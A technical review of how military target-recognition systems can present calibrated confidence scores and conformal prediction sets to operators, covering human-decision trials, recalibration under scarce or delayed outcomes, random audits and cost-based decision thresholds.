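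Rare classes need separate attention. If 1% of vehicles are civilian cars, a system could leave "civilian car" out of every set that should contain it and still reach 90% coverage, as long as it covers 91% of the other vehicles. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated a user who always picks the right label if it is in the set. That user's accuracy on each class equals the coverage of that class, so in the example above, even a perfect expert who relied on the sets would miss every civilian car. A modified method improved the results for the worst-served classes while only slightly lowering them for the best-served.

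The coverage guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift because the new pictures are not exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose haze makes the classifier give the true label a score below 0.15 in 30% of cases instead of 10%. Coverage falls to 70%, but the display still shows 90%. Sets can also grow longer, which limits the loss of coverage. When Zhang and colleagues added severe blur, snow or frost to photographs, the median set for hard images grew from 15 of 1,000 possible labels to between 41 and 63. Coverage in their samples of distorted images still tended to be around 80%, well below the 95% target. Developers can reweight the calibration cases if they know how conditions have changed, or keep adjusting the cutoff as correct answers come in.

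Sets don't help when the classifier has no label for a vehicle. Any set it gives is then wrong and may well contain a single label, so a short set doesn't rule out a new type of vehicle. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* says that researchers commonly associate these sets with ambiguity in the data, not with what the model hasn't learned.

### Do people make better decisions with sets?

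Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran three tasks with 450 online participants. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the conformal sets to that of the three-label lists. People could choose a label outside the set, and they saw the right answer after each response.

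| Task | Classifier's top answer right | Coverage of sets | Average set size | Gain in people's accuracy over lists of three (effect size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects photographed from difficult angles | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

All three differences were statistically significant, with medium effect sizes (the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread among participants). On the emotions task, people were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists of three.

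But the classifier alone was right 67.2% of the time on that task, so people would have done better by always accepting its top answer. They also did worse than the classifier on the names task, but better than it on the objects task. The trial shows that sets are better than fixed lists. It did not compare sets with the display most operators would otherwise have, because no group saw the classifier's top answer with a confidence score.

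Sets helped most when they contained a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues made the sets for the emotions task slightly longer, averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. On the objects task, a stronger classifier, which gave more one-label sets, helped people much more than a weaker one.

The sets had no consistent effect on speed. On the names task, people answered significantly faster with sets than with no help or with lists of three. Speed did not differ significantly on the other two tasks, though people without help were fastest on average on the emotions task.

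Sets also did harm where the classifier was weak. It was often wrong about bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people with sets tended to identify these objects less accurately than people without help. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so its result is less certain than the main one. Still, sets could make a crew less accurate on a vehicle type that the classifier recognises badly, even if they help on average.

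### Sets against a single scored answer

Zhang and colleagues did test a single answer with a score. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw the classifier's top answer with its score, its top ten answers with their scores, or a conformal set without scores. The table shows estimated accuracy for some of the groups of photographs.

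| Photographs | Average set size | No help | Top answer and score | Top ten and scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, shorter sets | 8 | not stated | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 5 or 28 | not stated | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

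On the hard distorted photographs, the sets were clearly better than the top answer, which was almost always wrong. But with longer sets, people did no better than those who had no help. On hard undistorted photographs, accuracy with sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average set grew from 8 labels to about 52.

On the easy distorted photographs, the classifier's top answer was always right and the sets always contained the right label, but people still did about ten points worse with sets. Long lists make it easy to miss the right label. When people shown sets answered wrongly on undistorted photographs, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

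Across all 16 photographs, people were right 66% of the time with sets, 64% with the top ten and 63% with the top answer. These averages depend heavily on the mix of photographs, three quarters of which were distorted. The trial may also have favoured sets, because those for the hard distorted photographs had 90% coverage, while the researchers usually saw roughly 80%. But a classifier for ten vehicle types would never produce a set of 91 labels, so operators might find sets easier to use than these participants did.

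### Should the operator have to choose from the set?

A system can either let operators choose a label outside the set or require them to choose from it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared the two designs with 2,751 online participants, who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Participants who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could choose outside it, at every level of coverage that a designer would sensibly choose.

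People who could choose a label outside the set found the right label there less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

If a set leaves out the true label, an operator who has to choose from it is certain to be wrong. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count the cases that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong because of the set. Suppose an operator would get 76 of 100 images right alone. The sets leave out the true label on ten images, six of which the operator would have got right, but they help correct 15 other mistakes. Accuracy rises to 85%, despite the six new errors. The researchers' method keeps such errors below a chosen rate, but they found a trade-off with accuracy.

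For a military operator, one of those six could be an ambulance whose set contains only "tank" and "truck". Forcing the operator to choose from the set therefore seems hard to justify where a wrong label could lead to an attack, even if it raises average accuracy. The operator needs at least a "none of these" button.

Average accuracy can also be a poor goal because the set that maximizes it may leave out the most likely label. De Toni and colleagues prove that the set that makes people most accurate is not always a conformal one. Put in terms of vehicles, their example has a 40% chance of a tank, 35% of a truck and 25% of a car. The user never confuses trucks with cars but often confuses both with tanks. Offering only {truck, car} gives the highest accuracy, 60%, while the best conformal set lists all three and gives 49%. But a user who had to choose from {truck, car} would misidentify every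 tank.

### Is there a right way to use a set?

Hullman and colleagues argue that nobody has defined the best way to use a conformal set. A set doesn't show which of its labels is more likely. Scores of 0.80 for tank and 0.17 for truck give {tank, truck}, and so do the reverse scores. An operator who already thinks the vehicle is a truck may see "truck" in the set and feel confirmed in both cases, even though a tank is nearly five times as likely in the first.

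An operator who knows nothing that the model doesn't can calculate the best decision from calibrated probabilities and the penalty for each mistake. Suppose a convoy commander has to decide whether to stop. The penalty is 100 points for driving on towards a tank, 10 for stopping when there is no tank, and zero otherwise. The classifier gives calibrated probabilities of 0.60 for truck, 0.26 for car and 0.14 for tank. The expected penalty is 14 points for driving on and 8.6 for stopping, so the convoy should stop. The conformal set is {truck, car}, because 0.14 is just below the cutoff, and a commander who sees only that set would probably drive on. The cutoff depends on the error rate that the developer chose, not on the penalty for missing a tank.

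Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues on the best way for a cautious person to use a set. Someone who wants to limit the worst outcome, and knows only the set and its coverage, should find the worst case for each action among the labels in the set, then choose the action whose worst case is least bad. With {tank, truck}, the worst case is 100 points for driving on and 10 for stopping, so the convoy stops. This rule still ignores labels outside the set, so with {truck, car} the convoy drives on. Its caution depends on the coverage, and a commander who worries about rare disasters would need coverage much higher than 90%.

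Calibrated probabilities are also hard to get, because the data needed to calibrate the scores for all classes together grows exponentially with the number of classes. A conformal set needs only one cutoff, which a developer can calculate from 99 cases.

Real people don't use probabilities perfectly either, as the radiologists with AI advice showed. Hullman and colleagues accept this and suggest that sets may help people who would otherwise read "tank, 62%" as simply "tank", because a second label is a more concrete reminder that the first could be wrong. But they also describe the differences between displays in existing trials as relatively small. The criticism is therefore strongest against replacing good scores with sets, and matters less if the available scores are badly calibrated.

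### One label, a few seconds

A set of labels without scores can make it harder for an operator to choose the one label to act on. Suppose a model gives calibrated scores of 0.62 for tank and 0.30 for truck, but the vehicle is too blurred for the operator to tell which it is. Accepting the top label would be right 62% of the time, while picking at random from {tank, truck} would be right only 46% of the time. Listing the more likely label first and showing both scores would avoid that loss of accuracy.

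The trials provide little evidence about time pressure. Cresswell and colleagues showed each object for only 0.22 seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. People took longer on pictures with larger sets, even when they had no help, so some of the delay comes from the pictures themselves. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people shown sets or ten answers took slightly longer than the others. A soldier who has about three seconds, like those in the US Army's virtual-reality study, might not have time to compare several labels.

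If the two or three labels in a set would all lead to the same action, the operator doesn't need to choose between them. A display could replace two types of tank with "tank, type uncertain". It needs to keep labels such as "tank" and "civilian car" separate because they would lead to different decisions.

A set with more labels can usefully prompt an operator to look again if there is time. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* suggests retesting patients whose set contains both possible results. Similarly, a drone operator who saw "tank or civilian car" could fly closer before deciding. In a study of cancer classification, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong.

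None of these trials tested soldiers or other specialists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call their participants "experts", but they were online volunteers with no special training. The closest evidence from professionals is in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), where radiologists judged whether computer-written X-ray reports were relevant and accurate, but did not make decisions using the sets. Their judgments matter because a coverage guarantee depends on what counts as a right answer, and an automatic comparison with a reference report can mark a correct finding as wrong.

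The most promising display for operators probably combines sets and scores. It would list every label in the set from most to least likely, each with its calibrated score. None of the three trials tested this display. A proper test would use trained crews and a time limit, and would compare the combined display with a single calibrated score on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

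## How can a fielded model be recalibrated when outcomes are scarce or late?

A developer can correct the general level of a fielded model's scores using a few dozen outcomes from randomly chosen alerts. Several hundred outcomes that units happened to learn may be less useful, because units rarely find out about right and wrong alerts equally often. Some methods need no outcomes, but each relies on an assumption that nobody can check without outcomes.

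### Why outcomes go missing

Armed forces check the effect of a strike through battle damage assessment, which may come days or weeks later or not at all. Rejected alerts usually get no follow-up, since few units would send a drone to check a vehicle they had dismissed. Radar detections are also hard to verify. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, explain that targets appear unpredictably and that labelling echoes requires manual checks, other sources or later analysis.

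The labels may also come from people who saw the score. Suppose 100 alerts each have a score of 90%, but only 70 are right. Analysts with blurred images of the aftermath spot ten of the 30 errors and accept the system's label for the other 20. The unit then records 90 alerts as right, and the scores look perfectly calibrated. No formula can correct these labels afterwards, so whoever supplies them shouldn't see the score first.

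### How a partial record misleads

Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, and the unit learns the outcome of 60% of the correct ones but only 20% of the wrong ones, because a burning tank is easier to confirm than an empty shed.

| Alerts | Number | Outcome learned | Outcomes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| Wrong | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 48% | 480 |

In the record, 420 of 480 alerts (87.5%) are right, although the true figure is 70%. If the scores average 70%, they are correct but look 17.5 points too low. Raising them to match the record would make the system overconfident.

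A longer record doesn't remove this bias. The odds that a recorded alert is right equal the true odds, 7:3, times the ratio of the two follow-up rates, 3. That gives 7:1, or 87.5%, however many alerts there are. Uneven follow-up can also make alerts look less accurate than they are. If reports of civilian harm led to investigations, and the unit learned of 60% of the wrong alerts and 20% of the right ones, only 44% of the recorded alerts would be right. Without any assumption about the 520 missing outcomes, the record in the table shows only that between 42% and 94% of the alerts were right.

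Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The usual correction is inverse probability weighting, which counts each known outcome as one divided by its chance of becoming known. Suppose the missing outcomes depend only on terrain:

| Terrain | Alerts | Right | Outcome learned | Right and wrong in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 600 | 540 | 70% | 378 and 42 |
| Forest | 400 | 160 | 10% | 16 and 24 |

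In the raw record, 394 of 460 alerts were right, or 86%. Weighting counts each outcome on open ground as 1.43 alerts and each one in the forest as ten. This gives the correct estimate, 700 right out of 1,000, or 70%. But the estimate is fragile, because changing one forest outcome moves it by a percentage point.

Weighting works only if the developer has recorded what affected whether outcomes arrived. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated a medical case in which only tested patients had known outcomes, and testing depended partly on a factor missing from the model's inputs. This selection made the model rank patients in the wrong order, and weights based on the inputs alone made no difference. Weights that included the missing factor restored a useful ranking, with an AUROC of 0.638.

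A developer may get no hint that something is missing. In an example from *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026), a model correctly predicts that half of all cases will lead to a complaint, yet the weighted average is 1.8 instead of the true 1.0 because complaints depended on the outcome itself, which the weights ignored. According to the paper, weighting also can't recover a kind of case that nobody ever reports. A unit that never follows up rejected alerts therefore can't use weighting to recover any of them.

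### Random audits

A random audit works even if the developer doesn't know why outcomes go missing. The unit picks alerts at random as they appear, including ones the operator rejects, and makes a special effort to identify each object, perhaps with a second drone pass. If 35 of 50 audited alerts are right, the 95% interval for the share of correct alerts runs from 56% to 81%, so those 50 outcomes are enough to rule out the 87.5% suggested by the other 480.

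The audit has to establish whether the model was right in each case, though. If the unit can't settle ten of the 50 cases, and the model was right in 28 of the other 40, the share of correct predictions in the sample could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, even before allowing for sampling error.

The lottery must give every alert some chance of being picked and record that chance, which can differ between alerts. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) considers an auditor who checks every case with a score above 0.5 and very few of the others. In one example outcomes rise with the score, and in another they fall. The true average outcome is 0.5 in both, but the plain average of the audited outcomes is close to 0.75 in the first and close to 0.25 in the second.

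*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) warns that auditors commonly check only the records that software has flagged, so they never see what it missed. It recommends sampling flagged and unflagged records separately. But misses can be rare, and in one of the paper's tests, a pilot audit of 400 records found only four misses, too few to reach a verdict.

*PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system of this kind for judging the quality of online content. People label most of the items the software escalates but only a sample of those it passes. The developers log each item's chance of being audited, weight the results and cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

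### Making the most of a few outcomes

With 50 outcomes, a developer can reliably fit only one parameter, and has to choose which one. Suppose a yes-or-no alarm gives all its audited alerts a score of 90%, and 70% of them are right. Subtracting 1.35 from the log-odds of every score fits these outcomes as well as dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2.6.

| Original score | After the shift in log-odds | After temperature scaling |
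|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 63% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 83% | 76% |

The shift is appropriate when targets have become more or less common, and temperature scaling when scores are too extreme in both directions. An auditor can't tell which of these happened from outcomes at a single score level, so an audit should include alerts with a range of scores.

**Bayesian updating** combines older data with new outcomes, much as the pooled estimate for rare conditions uses data from similar conditions. Suppose 180 of 200 alerts were right in acceptance tests, but 12 of the first 20 were right in the field. The estimated accuracy is 87% if every case counts equally, or 75% if the old tests count as only 20 cases.

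The weight on the old data reflects a judgment about how similar the old and new conditions are. If the weight is too high, the display will stay wrong for a long time without any visible sign. If the true rate is 60%, the estimate would take about 200 field outcomes to fall to 75% with the old tests at full weight, but about 20 with the reduced weight.

Choosing carefully which cases to label can make a small labeling budget more useful. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) suggests auditing uncertain and rare cases more often, then weighting each audited case by the inverse of its chance of selection. It also warns that very small chances make the result unstable. For example, an alert with a 1% chance of being audited counts as 100 alerts if it is selected.

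Measuring calibration takes far fewer checks than catching errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as a baseline for catching errors. A random auditor has to check 90% of all decisions to let through no more than 10% of errors on average.

### What hospitals have found

The longest records of calibration drift come from medicine. From 2014 to 2023, *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked three hospital models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia. A monitoring system triggered a correction whenever a model's calibration had worsened enough. The mortality model needed two corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

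Eight of those 12 corrections fell in 2014 or 2020, and none came after 2020. Annual updates would have been too slow in some years and unnecessary in others. The corrections stabilised calibration for the mortality and pneumonia models but didn't restore their accuracy. Only the readmission model recovered both calibration and accuracy.

Drift in medical models is often a change in the overall level of risk, which one number can correct. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* calls this level drift and contrasts it with structural drift, in which the predictors change in importance and the model needs refitting. In its intensive-care data from 2010 to 2020, many individual predictors had changed, but the changes partly cancelled out, so the model as a whole showed only level drift.

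Other studies favour small corrections. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that adjusting only the intercept (the shift in log-odds described above) was more reliable than refitting the whole model when current outcomes were limited and the error was mainly an overall shift. They also found that routine updates could add variability and that a more recent model was not automatically better. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* likewise found intercept correction simple and consistent, while a model fitted only to the new data varied more in some settings.

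*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports that a heart complication of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another. If nothing else differed, a model calibrated for the first city could be recalibrated for the second by multiplying the odds in every prediction by about 4.4.

Military developers can also start with the smallest correction, but it will probably work less often for them than for hospitals. They have fewer recorded outcomes than hospitals, which record deaths and readmissions for most patients, and they face adversaries who use decoys. A new sensor or new camouflage also changes the model's inputs, which is closer to structural drift.

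### Corrections that use no outcomes

Even when no outcomes arrive, the developer still has the new images and the scores. Each method for using them assumes that something has stayed the same:

| Method | What must stay the same | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting for changed inputs | How often a given kind of image shows a tank | Decoys that look like tanks |
| Correcting for changed base rates | What each class looks like | New camouflage |
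| Averaging the scores | Calibration | Haze that lowers accuracy more than scores |
| Counting the low scores | The link between low scores and errors | Confident errors on a new vehicle type |

**Reweighting for changed inputs** gives more weight to the labelled cases that resemble the new ones. In the earlier day and night example, it correctly gives 65% for alerts scored 80% when most of them come at night. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this method assumes the right answer for a given input hasn't changed. Suppose the new night flights are over snow, where 30% of these alerts are right instead of 50%. The true figure falls to 53%, but the estimate remains 65%.

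**Correcting for changed base rates** relies on each class looking the same as before. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) offers a partial check. The developer corrects the scores for the new base rate, then calculates the AUROC they imply if each is a true probability. If this AUROC differs from the original, something other than the base rate has changed. A match doesn't prove that the classes look the same, because other changes could leave the AUROC the same.

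**Estimating accuracy from the scores** is the most direct approach. The simplest version averages the scores, but this works only if they are still calibrated, which is in doubt. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which instead uses the share of scores below a threshold. Suppose a model is right on 80% of its labelled test cases. The developer picks the threshold that 20% of those cases score below, say 0.70. If 35% of the new cases score below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

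In tests on images and text, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of change, because the same unlabelled data can fit different error rates.

Suppose, for example, that half the objects in the test data are tanks, and the model reports a tank whenever it detects a turret. It detects one on 90% of tanks and 10% of other objects, so 90% of its tank alerts are right. In the field, it detects turrets on only 18% of objects. The same images and scores could arise in two ways. If 90% of the objects with detected turrets are still tanks, the alerts are as reliable as before. But if tanks have become rarer and look the same as before, they make up 10% of objects, and only half the alerts are right.

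Newer methods still need an assumption, though a different one. Zang and colleagues show that averaging the scores tends to overstate a radar detector's performance when conditions change. Their alternative measures how far the detector's outputs have moved from the mix of labels in the training data, and it gave better estimates on measured radar data. However, a real fall in the number of targets would also move the outputs, so the method could indicate that the detector is failing when the sector is only quiet.

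Rare classes need separate treatment because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They fitted a separate correction for each class and combined several kinds of score, which cut the error of their accuracy estimates by 43% on real-world classification tasks. The method still assumes that corrections fitted on the old data suit the new data.

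These methods are therefore better for flagging possible problems than for correcting scores. A sudden rise in low scores is a good reason to audit more alerts, but a stable estimate is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Updating after every outcome

If outcomes arrive steadily, the developer can adjust the scores after each one. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) does this by updating Platt scaling's multiplier a and shift b, which start at 1 and 0. In the simplest version, each outcome moves both numbers in proportion to the error. Suppose the first alert is scored 90% and turns out to be wrong, and the step size is 0.1. Then b falls by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so a falls by 0.09 × 2.20, or about 0.20. The next alert with an original score of 90% gets 84%. If the first alert had been right, the next would have got 90.5%. Gupta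 and Ramdas use a faster method, the online Newton step, which also uses earlier outcomes to set the size of each step.

In one simulation, the share of positive cases fell from 95% to 5% over 6,000 cases. The original model became steadily less accurate, while the updated scores adjusted to the change. In another, the original model ended up predicting the opposite of the truth, and the updates reversed its predictions. A simpler approach, refitting both numbers about every 100 outcomes, also did well.

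Gupta and Ramdas prove that their method does nearly as well as the best fixed choice of a and b. That choice may still be badly calibrated, so they add a second step that replaces each corrected score with the past accuracy of scores in the same range. For example, if corrected scores between 0.7 and 0.8 have been right 85% of the time so far, the system displays 85%.

Adaptive conformal inference does the same job for prediction sets. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate used to build the next set:

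α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the rate used for set t, and γ is the step size. err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate from 0.1000 to 0.0955, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises the rate from 0.1000 to 0.1005. One miss therefore offsets nine hits, and in the long run about one set in ten misses the true label.

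This holds however the data change, but the long run can be very long. The proven limit on the gap between actual and target error rates is

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

after T outcomes. With the numbers above, that is 181/T. After 1,000 outcomes, the method guarantees only that the error rate is below about 28%, and bringing the limit down to two points takes about 9,000 outcomes. It can do much better in practice. On share prices, its coverage stayed near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed sets failed. (Gibbs and Candès chose the four shares they display because the fixed method clearly failed on them.) A larger step size speeds up the guarantee, but the sets may then swing between too short and too long.

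Neither method corrects for missing outcomes, and faster updating would only produce the resulting errors sooner. With the follow-up rates in the first table, online Platt scaling would move a correct score of 70% towards 87.5%. Adaptive sets would settle at a 10% miss rate among *recorded* outcomes, which means 25% of all sets would miss.

### What delay does

When outcomes arrive late, both methods adjust to conditions that may have passed. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of τ steps splits the updates into τ separate sequences, each of which uses only one outcome in τ. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the delay, so with a delay of ten steps, the limit above becomes 1,810/T.

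They suggest comparing the delay, τ, with how long conditions last. If the correlation between errors fades over a typical time L, the share left when the outcome arrives is e^(−τ/L) in their simplest model. If L is three days in a region with passing haze and assessments take ten days, only about 4% of the correlation remains, so the system would be correcting today's scores for haze that has cleared.

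In simulations of that model, large steps worked best when the delay was much shorter than L, and small steps worked best once the delay was about as long as L. The ratio of delay to L was less informative for other kinds of change. After sudden shifts, coverage temporarily fell further when delays were longer. The study simulated errors in forecasts of quantities, not labels, so its exact thresholds may not apply to recognition systems.

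Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025) prove in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* that the online Newton step's extra loss grows no faster than the smaller of two quantities, which are the longest delay times the logarithm of the number of cases, and the square root of the sum of the delays. One outcome that arrives a year late therefore need not make the bound useless. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (2026) improves the bound by replacing the longest delay with the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once.

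A unit may also be unable to track every open case. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, study a system that can follow only K pending cases at a time. When only the maximum delay is known, their best policy is a form of random audit that selects cases with a fixed probability, follows each until its outcome arrives, and weights the results.

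The analysis suggests that tracking only a few open cases at a time is enough. If the longest delay is 1% of the total number of cases, the limit on the error is roughly proportional to 0.01 with unlimited tracking, 0.025 with four open cases and 0.1 with one. But this limit holds only if every delay has a known maximum, and if the enemy tows a wreck away, the outcome may never be known.

Delay can also bias the early record if wrong alerts take longer to settle, even when every outcome eventually arrives. Suppose 70 of 100 alerts are right, and within a week the unit confirms 80% of the right ones but identifies only 20% of the wrong ones. The record then has 56 right alerts and 6 wrong ones, so about 90% appear right instead of 70%. A developer should therefore wait until nearly all the outcomes in a batch are known before using it to change the scores.

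### A monitoring procedure

1. **Log every alert when it appears.** The log needs the original scores for all classes, the displayed score, the versions of the model and the correction, the sensor, the time and the conditions. It should also hold the operator's decision and the alert's chance of audit. When an outcome arrives, the unit adds its date, its source and whether the person who supplied it had seen the score.

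2. **Draw a random audit from all alerts.** A unit with 1,000 alerts a month could audit 50, with separate draws for accepted and rejected ones. It should count unresolved cases and not replace them with easier ones.

3. **Watch the unlabelled data every day.** A change in the share of low scores, or in how often the system reports each class, should lead to extra audits but not to an automatic correction.

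4. **Test calibration on complete batches.** Fifty outcomes a month will reveal a 20-point error but not a five-point one, so the developer should also pool several months if conditions were similar. Frequent testing causes false alarms. With a 5% chance of one each month, there is a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

5. **Refit when the error exceeds a limit set in advance.** *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with the intercept and slope, and retraining the model only if that isn't enough. The developer should then freeze the correction and test it on the next batch, as the developers of PinSieve do with their monthly thresholds. Crews need to know about the change, because those who had learned to discount the old scores might discount the corrected ones too.

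6. **Withdraw the score when nobody can vouch for it.** This applies as soon as a unit changes the sensor or moves to conditions with no test data, without waiting for errors to accumulate. It also applies if a correction fails on the next batch, if right alerts no longer score higher than wrong ones, or if outcomes arrive too late to describe current conditions. The display can then mark the condition as untested until a new audit supports a score.

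## How well calibrated must a score be before it is shown?

A score has to be accurate enough not to lead the operator to the wrong decision. The calibration needed varies by use, because it depends on the score at which the operator should switch from one decision to another and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Errors matter near the threshold

Suppose acting on a false target costs nine units and missing a real one costs one. If a share p of the alerts with a given score are real, acting on one costs 9 × (1 − p) on average, and ignoring it costs p. These are equal at p = 0.90, so the operator should act only above 0.90. In general,

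threshold = cost of a false action / (cost of a false action + cost of a miss)

Suppose the display shows 0.95 for alerts that are right only 85% of the time. The operator acts, with an average loss of 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 units per alert, when ignoring the alert would have meant an average loss of 0.85. If the display shows 0.60 for alerts that are right 70% of the time, the error is also 10 percentage points, but it adds no loss because the operator correctly ignores the alert at either score.

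A wrong score does damage only when it and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra loss per alert is then the sum of the losses from the two kinds of mistake, multiplied by the distance from the true rate to the threshold. Here it is 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. That distance can't be larger than the calibration gap, so if an extra loss of 0.2 units per alert is acceptable, a gap of up to two percentage points is safe. If the loss from each kind of mistake is one unit, the same tolerance allows a gap of ten percentage points.

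A limit on expected calibration error (ECE) does not account for any of this. The table compares two systems that each raise 100 alerts, 50 scored 0.95 and 50 scored 0.60.

| System | Right at 0.95 | Right at 0.60 | ECE | Extra cost if a false action costs 9 | Extra cost if a false action costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 85% | 60% | 0.05 | 25 | 0 |
| E | 95% | 70% | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |

System E is better for the higher-stakes decision, such as a strike, and System D for the lower-stakes one, such as sending a patrol, where the threshold is 0.67. Both systems would pass an ECE limit of 0.05 for both uses.

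Any cutoff implies a ratio between the harm of a false action and the harm of a miss, even though few commanders would assign a value to a civilian's life. A unit that acts on scores of 80% or higher is treating a false action as four times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone has said so. The law forbids some attacks regardless of this ratio.

The threshold also depends on the operator's own evidence. Suppose tanks and other vehicles are equally common, and the operator's evidence is independent of the system's. If that evidence alone makes a tank three times as likely as not, a score of 0.75 is enough for a combined probability of 90%. If it makes a tank half as likely as not, the score must be about 0.95. Calibration therefore matters across the range from 0.75 to 0.95, not only at 0.90.

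Testers should use most of their labelled cases to check scores near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, they need about 140 independent cases to show that alerts scored 0.95 belong above it. If 133 of those 140 alerts are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate starts just above 0.90. If 114 of 120 are right, the proportion is the same but the interval starts just below 0.90. Testers need far fewer cases to show that alerts scored 0.60 belong below the threshold, because if 12 of 20 are right, the interval ends at 0.78.

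### What a designer can show

| Display | What tests have to establish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number | Scores match hit rates wherever a decision could change | Looks just as precise when conditions change |
| Coarse band | The hit rate within each band | Hides differences inside a band |
| Number with its tested conditions | The hit rates in each listed condition | Can't allow for conditions that nobody records |
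| Abstention or handover | The error rate at the chosen cutoff | Leaves more cases for people |
| No score | The overall hit rate | Gives no way to tell strong alerts from weak ones |

An exact number is the most useful display if it is accurate. Each operator can apply their own threshold and combine the score with their own evidence, and a crew that changes systems doesn't have to relearn what "90%" means.

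A band such as "high" needs less evidence of calibration than an exact score, but it loses information. Suppose a display shows "high" for every score above 0.90, and the operator's own evidence halves the odds that the object is a tank. The combined chance of a tank is then 83% for a score of 0.91 and 98% for a score of 0.99. If the operator should act only in the second case, the display doesn't help, because it shows "high" in both. A band works best when everyone who uses it makes the same decision with the same threshold. The display should include the band's hit rate in tests, because people interpret words such as "likely" differently.

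A set of possible labels is another option, though the evidence that it helps is mixed.

### Letting the system decline to answer

Selective prediction means that a system answers only when its confidence is above a cutoff and leaves the other cases to a person. A higher cutoff usually lowers the error rate among the answers but also lowers the share of cases answered. (Researchers call this share "coverage", a word that has a different meaning for prediction sets.)

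*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured this trade-off with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older vision-language model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. With a low confidence cutoff, the model answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. With a higher cutoff, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% of those wrong. Raising the cutoff reduced errors from about 70 to 18, but it left 105 more questions unanswered, about half of which the model would have got right.

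The best cutoff depends on the loss from a handover, a rule that Ortiz credits to Chow in 1970. Suppose a second analyst can settle any case at a loss of 0.3 units, and the other losses are nine and one as before. Ignoring an alert has a lower expected loss than a handover only if the chance of a real target is below 0.30, and acting does only if that chance is above about 0.97. Cases in between should go to the analyst. A handover with a loss above 0.9 units is never worthwhile, because the better of acting and ignoring never has an expected loss higher than that.

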